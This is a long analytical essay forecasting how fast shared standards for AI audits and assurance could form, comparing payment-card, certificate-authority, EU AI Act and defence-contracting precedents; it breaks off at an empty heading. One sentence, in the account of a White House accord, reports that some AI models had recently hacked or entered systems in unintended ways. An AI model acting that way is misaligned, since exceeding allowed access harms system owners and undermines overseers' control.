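At each moment a company weighs the cost of a little more delay against the chance that its rival is about to give in. A company with a weak proposal expects its rival's to be better and concedes early, so the better proposal wins. The time at which a company with quality *q* concedes is

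*t*(*q*) = (*v*/*r*)[log *μ* − log *K*(*q*)],

where *r* is the rate at which delay reduces the value of agreement, *μ* is the average quality of proposals, and *K*(*q*) is the part of that average contributed by proposals better than *q*. If quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the formula becomes

*t*(*q*) = −(*v*/*r*) log(1 − *q*²).

The table applies this with *r* at 10 per cent a year. The talks end when the company with the weaker proposal gives in.

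| Vested interest (*v*) | Weaker proposal has quality 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Average over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.2 years | 0.7 years | 2.6 years | 0.6 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 years | 1.4 years | 5.1 years | 1.1 years |
| 1 | 0.9 years | 2.9 years | 10.2 years | 2.3 years |
| 2 | 1.9 years | 5.8 years | 20.4 years | 4.5 years |

The discount rate and the quality scale are invented, so the pattern matters more than the number of years. Doubling the vested interest doubles the wait. The wait is longest when both proposals are good, even though the choice between them matters least then.

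Farrell and Simcoe's remedy is a neutral party who lets the contest run for a while and then picks a winner at random. This could be a government with a deadline, a committee member with a casting vote, or a customer large enough to settle the contest by what it buys. The more the companies care about winning, the sooner the neutral party should step in. With the figures above, the best time is after 1.4 years if *v* is 0.5 and after ten months if *v* is 2.

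Two assumptions make Farrell and Simcoe's model too optimistic for AI: the companies earn nothing until they agree, and both would rather have the rival's standard than none. Frontier developers sell their models without a common audit standard, and some may prefer to have none. The model also rules out compromise, which biases it toward slower agreement, since real committees often finish a text sooner by leaving disputed points optional. For AI assurance, though, the optional part would probably be the risk thresholds.

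A market with one recognised leader can avoid a contest over standards, because the other companies expect to lose and give in at once. No frontier AI developer now has the standing that Farrell and Simcoe suggest IBM may once have had in computing and AT&T in American telephones.

Large companies split instead over the Unix operating system. Saloner (1988), in *Economic Issues in Computer Interface Standardization*, describes how AT&T, which owned Unix, agreed early that year to merge its version with features that Sun Microsystems used. Competitors feared that Sun would gain an advantage from helping to design the new interfaces. In May seven companies, among them IBM, DEC and Hewlett-Packard, set up the Open Software Foundation to develop an alternative, and each sponsor committed $4.5 million a year for three years. Talks about combining the two efforts continued until October, when AT&T's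 supporters formed their own group. The two groups did not merge until 1994. Almost every large computer maker had joined one of them, so market concentration had produced two well-funded standards.

### The payment card standard

Payment cards are the best case for the opposite view. In 1999 Visa announced security rules for businesses that handled card data, and it first applied them in 2001, according to Worldpay, a payment processor. MasterCard, American Express and Discover started their own programmes. A shop that took several brands of card therefore had to satisfy several sets of rules, which O'Reilly's *PCI DSS*, a guide to the standard, describes as a heavy burden.

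Visa and MasterCard published a joint standard, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), in December 2004. They made it by aligning their existing programmes, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *What is the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS)?* (2012). Its twelve basic requirements include installing a firewall and changing the passwords that come with new equipment. American Express, Discover, JCB, MasterCard and Visa set up the council on 7 September 2006 to maintain the standard, according to the council's *Five Leading Payment Brands Unite to Strengthen Global Data Security* (2006).

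Counting from 2001, the card companies took three to four years to move from rival schemes to a joint text, and five to six to put it under a common owner. Counting from Visa's announcement would add about two years. Even so, they were faster than the governments behind the Common Criteria, which took about eight years after ITSEC appeared.

Merchants also adopted the standard quickly. Visa required an annual on-site assessment of the largest, which each handled more than six million Visa transactions a year, and it could fine the banks that processed payments for merchants that fell short. In January 2008, Visa announced that more than three-quarters of the largest American merchants had shown that they complied, so the standard had reached majority use in that group about three years after publication. Most small merchants only assess themselves by questionnaire, so they do not count towards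 this milestone.

Staying compliant was harder than passing once. In Verizon's yearly reports on payment security, about 55 per cent of the organisations in the 2016 sample met every requirement at an interim check, compared with about 28 per cent in 2019 and 43 per cent in 2020. The samples do not represent all merchants, and a company can fix a fault before its final assessment, but the figures suggest that a valid certificate was a poor guide to a merchant's security during the rest of the year.

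The card companies could move fast because shops and payment processors had to follow the rules and pay for the firewalls and assessors, while the card companies shared the benefit of less fraud. Whether the final text looked more like Visa's or MasterCard's made little difference to either company's profits, so *D* and *v* were small. The card companies also kept control of enforcement. Visa's *Security Standards*, a page for its business customers, explains that the council owns the standard but Visa still manages compliance with it. A shop that refused the rules risked losing the ability to take cards.

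Frontier developers would be writing rules for themselves. Each has built tests and release procedures around its own thresholds. A common threshold close to one company's policy would require little change from that company, but its rivals might have to delay a model. Each developer therefore has a large vested interest in which threshold is chosen, and none can fine another for ignoring the agreed threshold.

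Frontier developers resemble Visa only in their dealings with the many companies that build products on their models. They could require those companies to get an assurance certificate, and pay for it, as a condition of access. That would help organisational assurance but would not advance audits of the developers themselves.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using President Trump's new term for AI. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The text fills a single page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models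 should set up:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways, as some had done in the months before.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
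4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Large listed companies organise their financial reporting in much the same way, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside accountant and an audit committee. But the outside accountant works to detailed published standards, and the accord has nothing comparable for AI. An outsider could establish that a company has no board committee, but could not judge its controls inadequate, because the signatories did not state what the controls must achieve. On the strict reading, the accord is therefore not a first text.

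The signatories promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. For now they have no new legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing.

Supporters of the accord stressed responsibility and trust. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Zuckerberg spoke of the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended. Amodei also signed, but told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

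The most specific criticism came from Avani Desai, chief executive of Schellman, an audit firm that sells accredited AI assurance. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may carry out the independent assessments, what independence requires or how assessors should handle conflicts of interest. A firm could therefore assess controls it had helped design, and two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties and independent checks on the assessors' work. Firms like hers would gain business from such rules, but the gaps are plain from the accord's terms.

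The six companies agreed quickly partly because they were giving up little. They had already adopted several of the practices (Deutscher 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). The accord shows that a small group can sign a page of general principles soon after a president asks for one. It is much weaker evidence about how quickly such a group could agree on thresholds or pass marks, on which the companies differ.

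It also leaves out companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, which have published frontier safety policies but did not sign. The six signatories are one short of the seven companies needed for majority use.

The six companies do not appear to have announced a standards meeting or published a joint text by early December 2026, though they may have met privately. On 6 November Desai was still urging them to set expectations for assessors. The promised meetings also have no neutral party to break a deadlock. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, while Deutscher says the White House was considering it. The board could break deadlocks if its members did not work for the developers and could decide between competing proposals.

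### The Frontier Model Forum

The leading developers had a place to agree on practices long before the accord. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier safety, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum has published early best practices for safety evaluations and, in 2025, technical reports on risk thresholds, capability assessments, safeguards and third-party assessment. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities.

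These publications give developers a common vocabulary and describe sensible ways to do the work. A company can follow the advice on setting thresholds and still choose its own, so an auditor cannot use the advice to pass or fail a company.

The forum is a fair test of whether having few parties is enough to produce agreement. It began with four members and grew to six, all with technical staff who understood the subject. More than two years after it started, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI still had the different thresholds for biological and chemical weapons that METR recorded. The small membership had not produced agreement on these thresholds, which matter most for an audit. This does not prove that anyone was holding out, because the members may have learned from the differences or thought a common threshold premature.

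### Buyers and insurers

If developers have little reason to impose a standard on themselves, someone else may have to impose one, as the card companies did. Farrell and Simcoe's survey gives several examples of customers taking this role. Walmart helped standardise radio tags for goods by committing to one specification. Film studios helped end the contest between the Blu-ray and HD DVD disc formats. Cable companies together developed the protocol for cable modems.

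According to Deutscher, more than 250 executives of Fortune 500 companies contributed to AIUC-1, the standard for AI agents. Their companies buy so much software that a few dozen of them could make one certificate a normal condition of sale. A common certificate would also save them from reading a different report for every supplier. Desai notes that the joint offering of AIUC-1 with the accountants' SOC 2 report includes quarterly retesting, which suits products that change often.

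Large buyers can speed agreement only if they ask for the same certificate. If one customer asked for AIUC-1 and another for ISO/IEC 42001, a supplier would have to pay for both, as shops paid to meet separate Visa and MasterCard security rules before 2004. Those two companies could agree on one standard between themselves, but hundreds of large buyers would need a government, a trade association or a dominant cloud company to coordinate them.

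Buyers also have less power over frontier developers than over ordinary suppliers, because a business that wants one of the best models has only a few companies to choose from. Market concentration lets the side with fewer members impose terms, as Visa could on shops that could not easily do without it. In frontier AI, that side is the developers. The main exception is a government that buys on a large scale. American agencies made the Orange Book the norm for their own operating systems, though this took about 12 years.

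Insurers can refuse cover to companies without an assessment or charge them more. They have had more opportunity to do this since January 2026, when Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. A company whose policy has such an exclusion needs separate cover, and the insurer that sells it can ask for evidence. The AI Underwriting Company already does this through AIUC-1.

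Insurers have less leverage than the card companies because a company can go without AI insurance, and the richest developers can bear many losses themselves. Insurers that compete with the AI Underwriting Company may also prefer not to build their policies around its standard, which could lead to several questionnaires, much like the card brands' separate programmes in 2001. The losses that insurers worry about, such as an agent giving a customer wrong information, also overlap only partly with the severe risks in frontier safety policies.

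### How much to shorten the forecast

Having only a few dominant companies should shorten the forecast most for majority use of a standard in frontier model auditing. Seven of twelve audits would be a majority, whereas information security certification had to reach hundreds of thousands of organisations. Once the developers agree on a common text, a reasonable estimate for majority use is one to three years. A split like the one over Unix could still prevent it, for example if two rival standards were each used in six audits.

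There is less reason to shorten the forecast for a first text in frontier auditing. The accord and the forum's reports suggest that a small group can write down existing practices quickly, which justifies taking six months to a year off the three years or more that a contested standard would otherwise need. A larger reduction would require evidence that the companies can agree on requirements that some of them do not already meet.

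The estimated time to a shared text in frontier auditing should stay as it is. This is where the companies have the most to lose from adopting a rival's thresholds, they can keep selling models in the meantime, and nobody has the authority to break a deadlock. If a neutral board or a large public buyer gained that authority, the three to four years that Visa and MasterCard needed would be a sensible guide, counted from when rival audit texts exist.

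This forecast does not yet shorten the time to any milestone for organisational assurance. Large buyers could change that by agreeing on one certificate and refusing suppliers without it. If they did, the payment card record suggests that most large suppliers would use it in about three years, with smaller companies far behind. Neither history gives a reason to expect consistent results any sooner, because a dominant company can require an assessment without ensuring that two assessors would agree.

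## Whether legal mandates speed agreement

Governments, unlike buyers and insurers, can make an assessment compulsory for every company in a market. A law can order a standards body to write a standard by a certain date, or order companies to undergo checks whether or not a standard exists. The EU's AI Act is the main example of the first approach, and a new Illinois law on frontier developers takes the second.

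### The EU's request for AI standards

The AI Act, published in July 2024, sets general requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For example, a system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy. European standards are supposed to turn these requirements into something an engineer can test. If a company follows a harmonised standard, meaning one whose reference the European Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. The Commission describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, since an authority that doubts the company has to show that it falls short. Companies may ignore the standards, but they then have to justify their own methods.

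CEN and CENELEC, two associations of national standards bodies that write most European standards, set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. In May 2023 the European Commission asked them for standards on high-risk AI by April 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The request covers ten areas, including risk management, datasets, human oversight, cybersecurity and quality management.

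That allowed 23 months. In slides from 2024, CEN-CENELEC said standards usually take three to five years and proposed to finish in two, partly by adopting or adapting ISO and IEC texts. The Commission puts the European average at six years and wants to cut it to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

CEN and CENELEC missed the April deadline. The Commission updated its request in June 2025 and gave them until August, and they missed that deadline too.

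The timetable had little chance of working. Legislators did not finish the Act until the summer of 2024, so for more than half of the 23 months the committee was writing standards for a law that could still change. The plan to borrow international texts also failed for some of the most important standards. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (September 2024), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, reported that JTC 21 had declined to develop the risk management and trustworthiness standards jointly with ISO and IEC because of the specific European context. The Commission also found that the goals and definitions in ISO/IEC 42001 differ from those of the quality management system that the Act requires, and asked for a separate standard.

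Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise, ETUC reported in December 2025. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, an industry group, says that the committee is one of the largest and most diverse in European standardisation, and that the Act calls for standards in areas with no established practice. He also points to earlier delays under other EU laws. Manufacturers of radio equipment had no harmonised standard for some cybersecurity duties until 2025, and the revision of a cement standard took more than a decade.

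### The October 2025 fast track

A European standard normally goes through two votes. National standards bodies collect comments on a draft and vote on it in the public enquiry, then the committee revises the draft and sends it to a formal vote. In October 2025 the boards that oversee CEN and CENELEC adopted two exceptional measures for the AI standards. They allowed a draft that passed its enquiry to be published without the formal vote, and they asked JTC 21 to have a small group of already active experts finish the six most delayed drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* gives the last quarter of 2026 as the new target. Two weeks earlier the boards had frozen new projects unrelated to the Commission's request.

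EN 18286, on quality management systems for companies that provide AI systems, was the first draft to go through the enquiry. The working group agreed on it unanimously on 14 October 2025, but national members voted it down in the enquiry, which closed in January. Too few countries voted in favour, they represented too small a share of the population, and the draft drew 1,288 comments, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The committee scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March to deal with the disputed comments.

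Because the draft had failed its enquiry, it could not skip the formal vote. CEN's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), lists 11 June 2026 as the vote's closing date. Skipping the vote would have saved less than five months, and the standard was 15 months late.

EN 18286 came out in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced on 30 July that the standard was out, and Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, gives the publication date as 12 July, although the catalogue entry lists 4 August. The Official Journal reference followed in October through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which Digital Policy Alert lists as in force from 14 October.

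EN 18286 took 38 months from the Commission's request to publication and 41 months to become a harmonised standard. Both figures are well below the six-year European average, although that average may be counted from a different starting point. They are also close to the average for internet standards in Huitema's sample, which had no legal mandate.

### The remaining standards and the postponed law

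As of 21 October 2026, EN 18286 was still the only harmonised standard under the AI Act. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government list, shows that standards were unfinished in July for risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias, datasets and conformity assessment (the procedure for showing that a system meets the law).

Individual drafts kept slipping. Hallensleben (2025), who chaired JTC 21, expected in May 2025 that most drafts would enter public enquiry from the third quarter of that year and reach mature content by early 2026. In late 2025 the working group on datasets and bias expected a first working draft around the turn of the year. By February 2026 it was aiming to send its drafts to the Commission by mid-June, before any enquiry had begun. The cybersecurity draft needed a comprehensive rewrite because the Commission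 had decided it did not yet meet the conditions for a harmonised standard.

The delay led the EU to amend the law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, says the burden on companies is heavier than legislators had expected because standards and national authorities were not ready on time. It postpones the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and policing from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amendment appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the first set of rules was due to apply.

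The Commission had proposed that the high-risk rules start only once standards and other support were available. That would have given anyone who wanted to postpone the law a reason to slow down the committee. Fixed dates remove that incentive, but legislators may not keep them, and companies have already seen the dates move once.

### Speed and consensus

Some experts on the committee objected to the October 2025 measures, according to the November edition of ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), and the chair drew up an implementation plan to take account of their concerns. The objection is understandable, because a working group that receives a finished draft "for information and final comments" has less influence than one that writes it. If a draft passes its enquiry, comments from countries that voted against it wait for the next version, which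 may be years away. Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* describes heated debates about working methods, participation and governance.

CEN and CENELEC reply that the measures are temporary, that only experts already active in the committee join the drafting group, and that the enquiry remains open to all national members and stakeholders. The history of EN 18286 supports the last point, since national members used the enquiry to reject a draft that the working group had approved unanimously. But that vote also suggests that a smaller drafting group could cause delays, because a draft shaped by fewer people may be more likely to be rejected.

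The evidence that haste reduced the content is firmer. The working group on risk management set aside its catalogue of AI risks to finish the main standard sooner, and planned to return to the catalogue in 2026. Assessors without a common list of risks are more likely to look for different things, so this cut may speed up the text but delay consistent results.

The process is also hard for outsiders to follow because confidentiality rules cover all projects in progress. The European Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry in September 2025. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that she asked the Commission on 27 November to make the development of these standards more transparent.

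### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act also covers general-purpose models, including those that frontier developers build. Legislators chose not to wait for a standard for these models and told the Commission's AI Office to have a code of practice ready by 2 May 2025, three months before the developers' duties took effect. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from around a thousand participants. Drafting began at a meeting on 30 September 2024, and the Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025, just over nine months later and ten weeks after the deadline.

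The experts could move fast because they controlled the text and no country had a vote on it. They also wrote for a few dozen companies at most, and the legal duties began on 2 August 2025 as planned. Most of the leading Western developers signed, though Meta declined.

The code is weaker than a harmonised standard. It gives no presumption of conformity, as the European Union confirmed in its July 2026 amendment. It also leaves companies to set their own risk thresholds, so it does not count as a first text under the strict reading.

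Parts of the code were also unclear. In October 2026, fifteen months after the code was published, the European Commission's technology department published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of one of the code's commitments. The commitment requires a company to divide responsibility for severe risks into four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It also requires adequate resources and a "healthy risk culture". The analysis interprets the wording, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and turns it into a checklist. Auditors need this detail, and a standards committee would usually have argued over it before publication.

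By October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. If it requested them in early 2027 and the first one took as long as EN 18286, that standard would be published in about March 2030.

### The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification

The US Department of Defense has spent longer than the EU on a comparable mandate, even though, unlike the EU, it already had a written standard. From the end of 2017, its contracts required suppliers that handle sensitive but unclassified information to meet NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements. Suppliers vouched for their own compliance, and in July 2019 the department's inspector general reported that contractors were not meeting the requirements consistently.

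By then the department had announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which outside assessors would check suppliers before they could win contracts. Version 1.0, published on 31 January 2020, had five levels and required outside certification at each. The department planned to put the requirement into its first tenders that autumn and into all relevant contracts by October 2025.

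Suppliers, especially small ones, complained about the cost, and the department received more than 850 comments on its interim rule. In November 2021 it cut the levels to three and let companies at the lowest level, and some at the middle one, assess themselves. It then had to write two sets of regulations. The set establishing the programme became final in October 2024, and the set putting it into contracts took effect on 10 November 2025, more than six years after the department announced the programme.

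Even then, the first phase relied mostly on self-assessment. The rule scheduled outside certification at the middle level to become a general condition from 10 November 2026 and set full coverage for November 2028.

The department's estimates show how much demand a mandate can create. It expected more than 75,000 companies to need an outside certificate at the middle level, not far below the worldwide number of ISO/IEC 27001 certificates at the end of 2024. The difficulty is finding enough assessors, since fewer than a hundred firms were authorised to carry out these assessments when the contract rule took effect. A certificate lasts three years, so a hundred firms would each have to complete about 250 assessments a year.

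The rule also ties suppliers to an old version of the standard. NIST published a third revision of SP 800-171 in May 2024, but the programme rule issued five months later kept the second because suppliers and assessors had prepared for it. Citing a standard in law keeps its text stable enough to audit but makes it slow to update. Slow updates are a bigger problem in AI, where audit findings go out of date sooner.

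### Audit laws in the American states

Three American states passed laws in 2026 on outside audits of AI. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* summarises them. The coalition campaigns for such laws and advised lawmakers on the Illinois and California bills, so its account of what the laws will achieve is likely to be optimistic.

Illinois went furthest with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which requires frontier developers to have an independent outside audit every year and sets rules on auditors' access, record-keeping and publication of the results. Developers must also publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, update it each year, and report on new or substantially changed models before deploying them.

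California passed two laws on AI auditors. SB 813 asks the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups to set standards and procedures for independent verification organisations, the state's term for outside assessors. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit.

Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend a bill, which legislators could take up in early 2027.

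The Illinois law is binding, unlike the White House accord. It still leaves auditors without common criteria, as the accord does, if they check each company against a framework that the company wrote. The California working groups could supply common criteria. Most American frontier developers have their headquarters in California, so criteria that the state adopted would reach them quickly, and an auditor on the state's register would have good reason to use the same method for an Illinois audit.

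Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI by early December 2026, but none had become law, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) from the news outlet Transformer. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before release, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding safety standards. None of the bills would override stronger state laws, so a federal scheme could add requirements on top of the states' own.

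### Planned and actual durations

The European and American cases all took longer than their planners expected.

| Mandate | Clock starts | Planned | Actual | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First AI Act standard published | May 2023, request | 23 months | 38 months | 1.7 |
| All ten areas of the request | May 2023, request | 23 months | Unfinished at 41 months (October 2026) | At least 1.8 |
| Code of practice | September 2024, first meeting | 7 months | 9 months | 1.3 |
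| CMMC in its first contracts | Mid-2019, announcement | About 15 months | About 77 months | About 5 |
| CMMC in all relevant contracts | Mid-2019, announcement | About 76 months | About 113 months, if the timetable holds | 1.5 |

Five rows from three programmes are too few for an average to mean much, and two of the rows concern unfinished work. They do suggest a rule of thumb for texts: multiply the official timetable by between 1.3 and 1.8. Objections to a text caused delays of months. The one ratio far outside that range is for the step that made suppliers' contracts depend on the result of the checking, which the Defense Department completed five years late because of objections to who would pay for it.

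Standards for the EU's newer security law, the Cyber Resilience Act, have also come late. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* dates the standard's publication to 18 November, nearly two years after the Act entered into force. The Act covers the security of connected products, and manufacturers have until December 2027 to meet its main duties.

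### One text for each jurisdiction

A mandate makes agreement easier within the territory it covers. CEN and CENELEC's members must adopt each European standard unchanged as a national standard. They come from 34 countries, including some outside the EU, such as Britain, Switzerland and Türkiye. EN 18286 therefore gives those countries one text on AI quality management instead of up to 34. No voluntary scheme has done anything similar for AI as quickly.

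The same law led to a European standard, EN 18286, that competes with the international one, ISO/IEC 42001. A company that sells high-risk AI in Europe now has a reason to follow EN 18286, while its customers elsewhere may ask for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. JTC 21 has also been working to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as a voluntary European standard with no legal effect under the Act. An annex to the draft of EN 18286 maps its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, which helps a company prepare for both, but the two standards remain separate.

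The split was deliberate and defensible. The Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation manage AI in line with its own objectives. If the committee had adopted the international text unchanged, it would have finished sooner, but companies could not have used the standard to show compliance with the law. Any government whose law has aims of its own will face the same choice. The Defense Department also chose separate requirements, and does not accept an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate in place of CMMC.

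American states may diverge less. The Transparency Coalition reports that state lawmakers are using NIST's voluntary AI framework as their baseline, so their texts would at least share definitions. The same companies are also involved in each state, and they have a strong interest in a single audit that satisfies every legislature. However, the summaries of the three laws include no requirement that one state accept an audit done for another.

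A mandate may also create less demand than it appears to. Among the high-risk uses the AI Act lists, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can require an assessment by an outside body. Providers of hiring or credit-scoring tools check their own systems. A biometric provider that follows harmonised standards in full may also choose to check its own system, so new standards can reduce the number of outside assessments. Smith describes the same effect for radio equipment, where manufacturers without a harmonised standard had to plan for an expensive outside assessment. Self-declarations do not count towards majority use, so the AI Act will do less for that milestone than the number of companies it covers suggests.

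### Adjusting the forecast for mandates

Legal mandates shorten the forecast most for the first text on frontier model auditing. Developers covered by the Illinois law will need auditors, auditors will need criteria they can defend, and California has begun a process to write some. Cutting another year from the estimate is reasonable, beyond the six months to a year already cut because few companies are involved. A firm legal deadline for the criteria would justify a larger cut, given how quickly the EU's code appeared, but neither state law appears to set one.

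If auditors then choose the same criteria, compulsory annual audits also make the shorter end of the one-to-three-year estimate for majority use more likely.

For organisational assurance, the mandate makes an early shared text less likely. The card companies had no legislatures to satisfy, so the Common Criteria, whose governments had separate national requirements, is still the better guide. It took eight years, and the same period counted from the publication of EN 18286 in July 2026 would end in July 2034. Agreement could come sooner if ISO and IEC used their next revision of ISO/IEC 42001 to absorb the European requirements, or if the Commission accepted a certificate for one standard as partial evidence for the other.

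## Whether incidents speed agreement

A serious incident can push companies and governments to accept a standard they had been putting off. After the 2011 breach of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, the industry adopted a common standard for certificate authorities within three months, but most of the text predated the breach.

### DigiNotar and the Baseline Requirements

DigiNotar was a certificate authority, a company that issues the digital certificates websites use to prove their identity. A browser accepts a site's certificate if it traces back to an authority on the browser's trusted list. Someone who obtains a false certificate for google.com can pose as Google and read what users send.

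An intruder got into DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June 2011 and reached its secure network on 1 July (iTnews, *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch Govt*). The first known fraudulent certificate dates from 10 July (Dark Reading, *Stolen Digital Certificates Compromised CIA, MI6, Tor*). DigiNotar detected the breach on 19 July but kept it quiet. The public learned of it on 29 August, when a fraudulent Google certificate turned up in Iran (Fox-IT's interim report, Prins 2011, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*). *DigiNotar investigators uncover woeful security* (iTnews) reports 531 fraudulent certificates and up to 300,000 Iranian users who may have been affected.

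The CA/Browser Forum, a group of certificate authorities and browser makers, adopted common rules on 22 November, 85 days after the public learned of the breach. The rules, published as *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Publicly-Trusted Certificates* (2011), took effect on 1 July 2012.

Members had been working on those rules for two years by April 2011, when the forum released a draft for public comment (Davidson 2011, *CA/Browser Forum releases draft SSL Baseline Requirements for public input*). About nine-tenths of the time between the start of that work and the rules' adoption had passed before the breach became public. Draft 16 was already circulating in September 2010, when Gervase Markham of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, warned that the requirements "may or may not even ever be issued" (Markham 2010, *CABForum Minimum Requirements*).

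The tables of contents give a rough measure of how much was already written. Fourteen of the 15 sections in Draft 16 have a counterpart in the final text. So do 17 of the 18 sections in the CA/Browser Forum's April 2011 draft, apart from small changes of wording. These counts overstate the continuity, because the text under a heading can change. The forum was already rewriting the audit section in May 2011, as the mailing-list discussion *New Baseline Requirements Draft available* (2011) shows. By September it had also added a subsection on system security, and DigiNotar, which the April draft listed as a member, was no longer listed.

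The requirements did little about the weakness that let the intruder in. Investigators found that DigiNotar lacked basic security controls, but the requirements dealt mostly with how authorities check applicants and issue and revoke certificates. The CA/Browser Forum had to write separate network security rules, which it had drafted by May 2012 and adopted that August, eleven months after the breach became public.

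An intruder had already broken into another authority, Comodo, in March 2011, and investigators found signs that the same person was responsible for the DigiNotar breach, according to Threatpost's *Final Report on DigiNotar Hack Shows Total Compromise of CA Servers*. The public draft came out a few weeks after the Comodo breach, but the forum still had not adopted it when the DigiNotar breach became public.

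### The power of the browser makers

The forum noted in the requirements that they would bind nobody until browser makers enforced them. Enforcement was simple because browser makers decide which authorities their browsers trust. If one removes an authority, its users see a warning on every website that bought a certificate there, and the authority can no longer sell usable certificates. Google, Microsoft and Mozilla removed DigiNotar, as IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* describes, and a court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September. Browser makers could already drop an authority that lacked an annual audit report, according to the CA Security Council's *Standards and Industry Regulations Applicable to Certification Authorities* (2013).

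The final requirements list 40 certificate authorities and seven makers of browsers and similar software as members. As with payment cards, a small group could impose rules on a larger one without bearing most of the cost. Authorities had some reason to welcome the rules. The security researcher Tom Ritter wrote in 2011 that, from what he had heard, they would accept costlier checks only if their competitors had to make them too.

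Mozilla had told certificate authorities in spring 2011 that it intended to add the requirements to its own policy, and it did so in February 2013, about eighteen months after the breach became public. Enforcement against large authorities was slower. Google first proposed withdrawing trust from Symantec's certificates in March 2017, after repeated errors, but did not finish doing so until October 2018 because many websites depended on them.

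Browser makers also enforced a newer system, Certificate Transparency, in which authorities record every certificate they issue in public logs. Google can then notice, for example, a certificate for google.com that it never requested. Two Google engineers proposed the system in November 2011, and the IETF published it as an experimental RFC in June 2013. Google's Chrome required it for one class of certificates from 2015 and for all certificates issued after 30 April 2018. Apple followed that October, and Firefox in 2025. Chrome's rule for all new certificates came six years and eight months after the same breach, partly because nobody had a draft when the breach happened and partly because engineers had to build the logs.

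### A breach that produced no common standard

Equifax, an American credit reporting company, announced on 7 September 2017 that intruders had taken personal data. It eventually estimated that about 147 million people were affected. The intruders had used a software flaw for which a fix had been available since March.

Members of Congress held hearings and introduced bills, but did not pass a national standard for how companies secure personal data. They had disagreed for more than a decade about whether such a law should override state laws. Their main response, in May 2018, was to make credit freezes free. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) already had a security rule that covered Equifax, but the rule was general and the FTC could not fine a company for a first violation. The FTC added specific requirements in 2021, through a review it had begun in 2016, and only for financial companies.

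New York's financial regulator was better prepared because its detailed cybersecurity rules for banks and insurers had been in force since March 2017. Within two weeks of the Equifax announcement, the state proposed extending them to credit reporting companies, and it finalized the extension in June 2018.

### A testable claim

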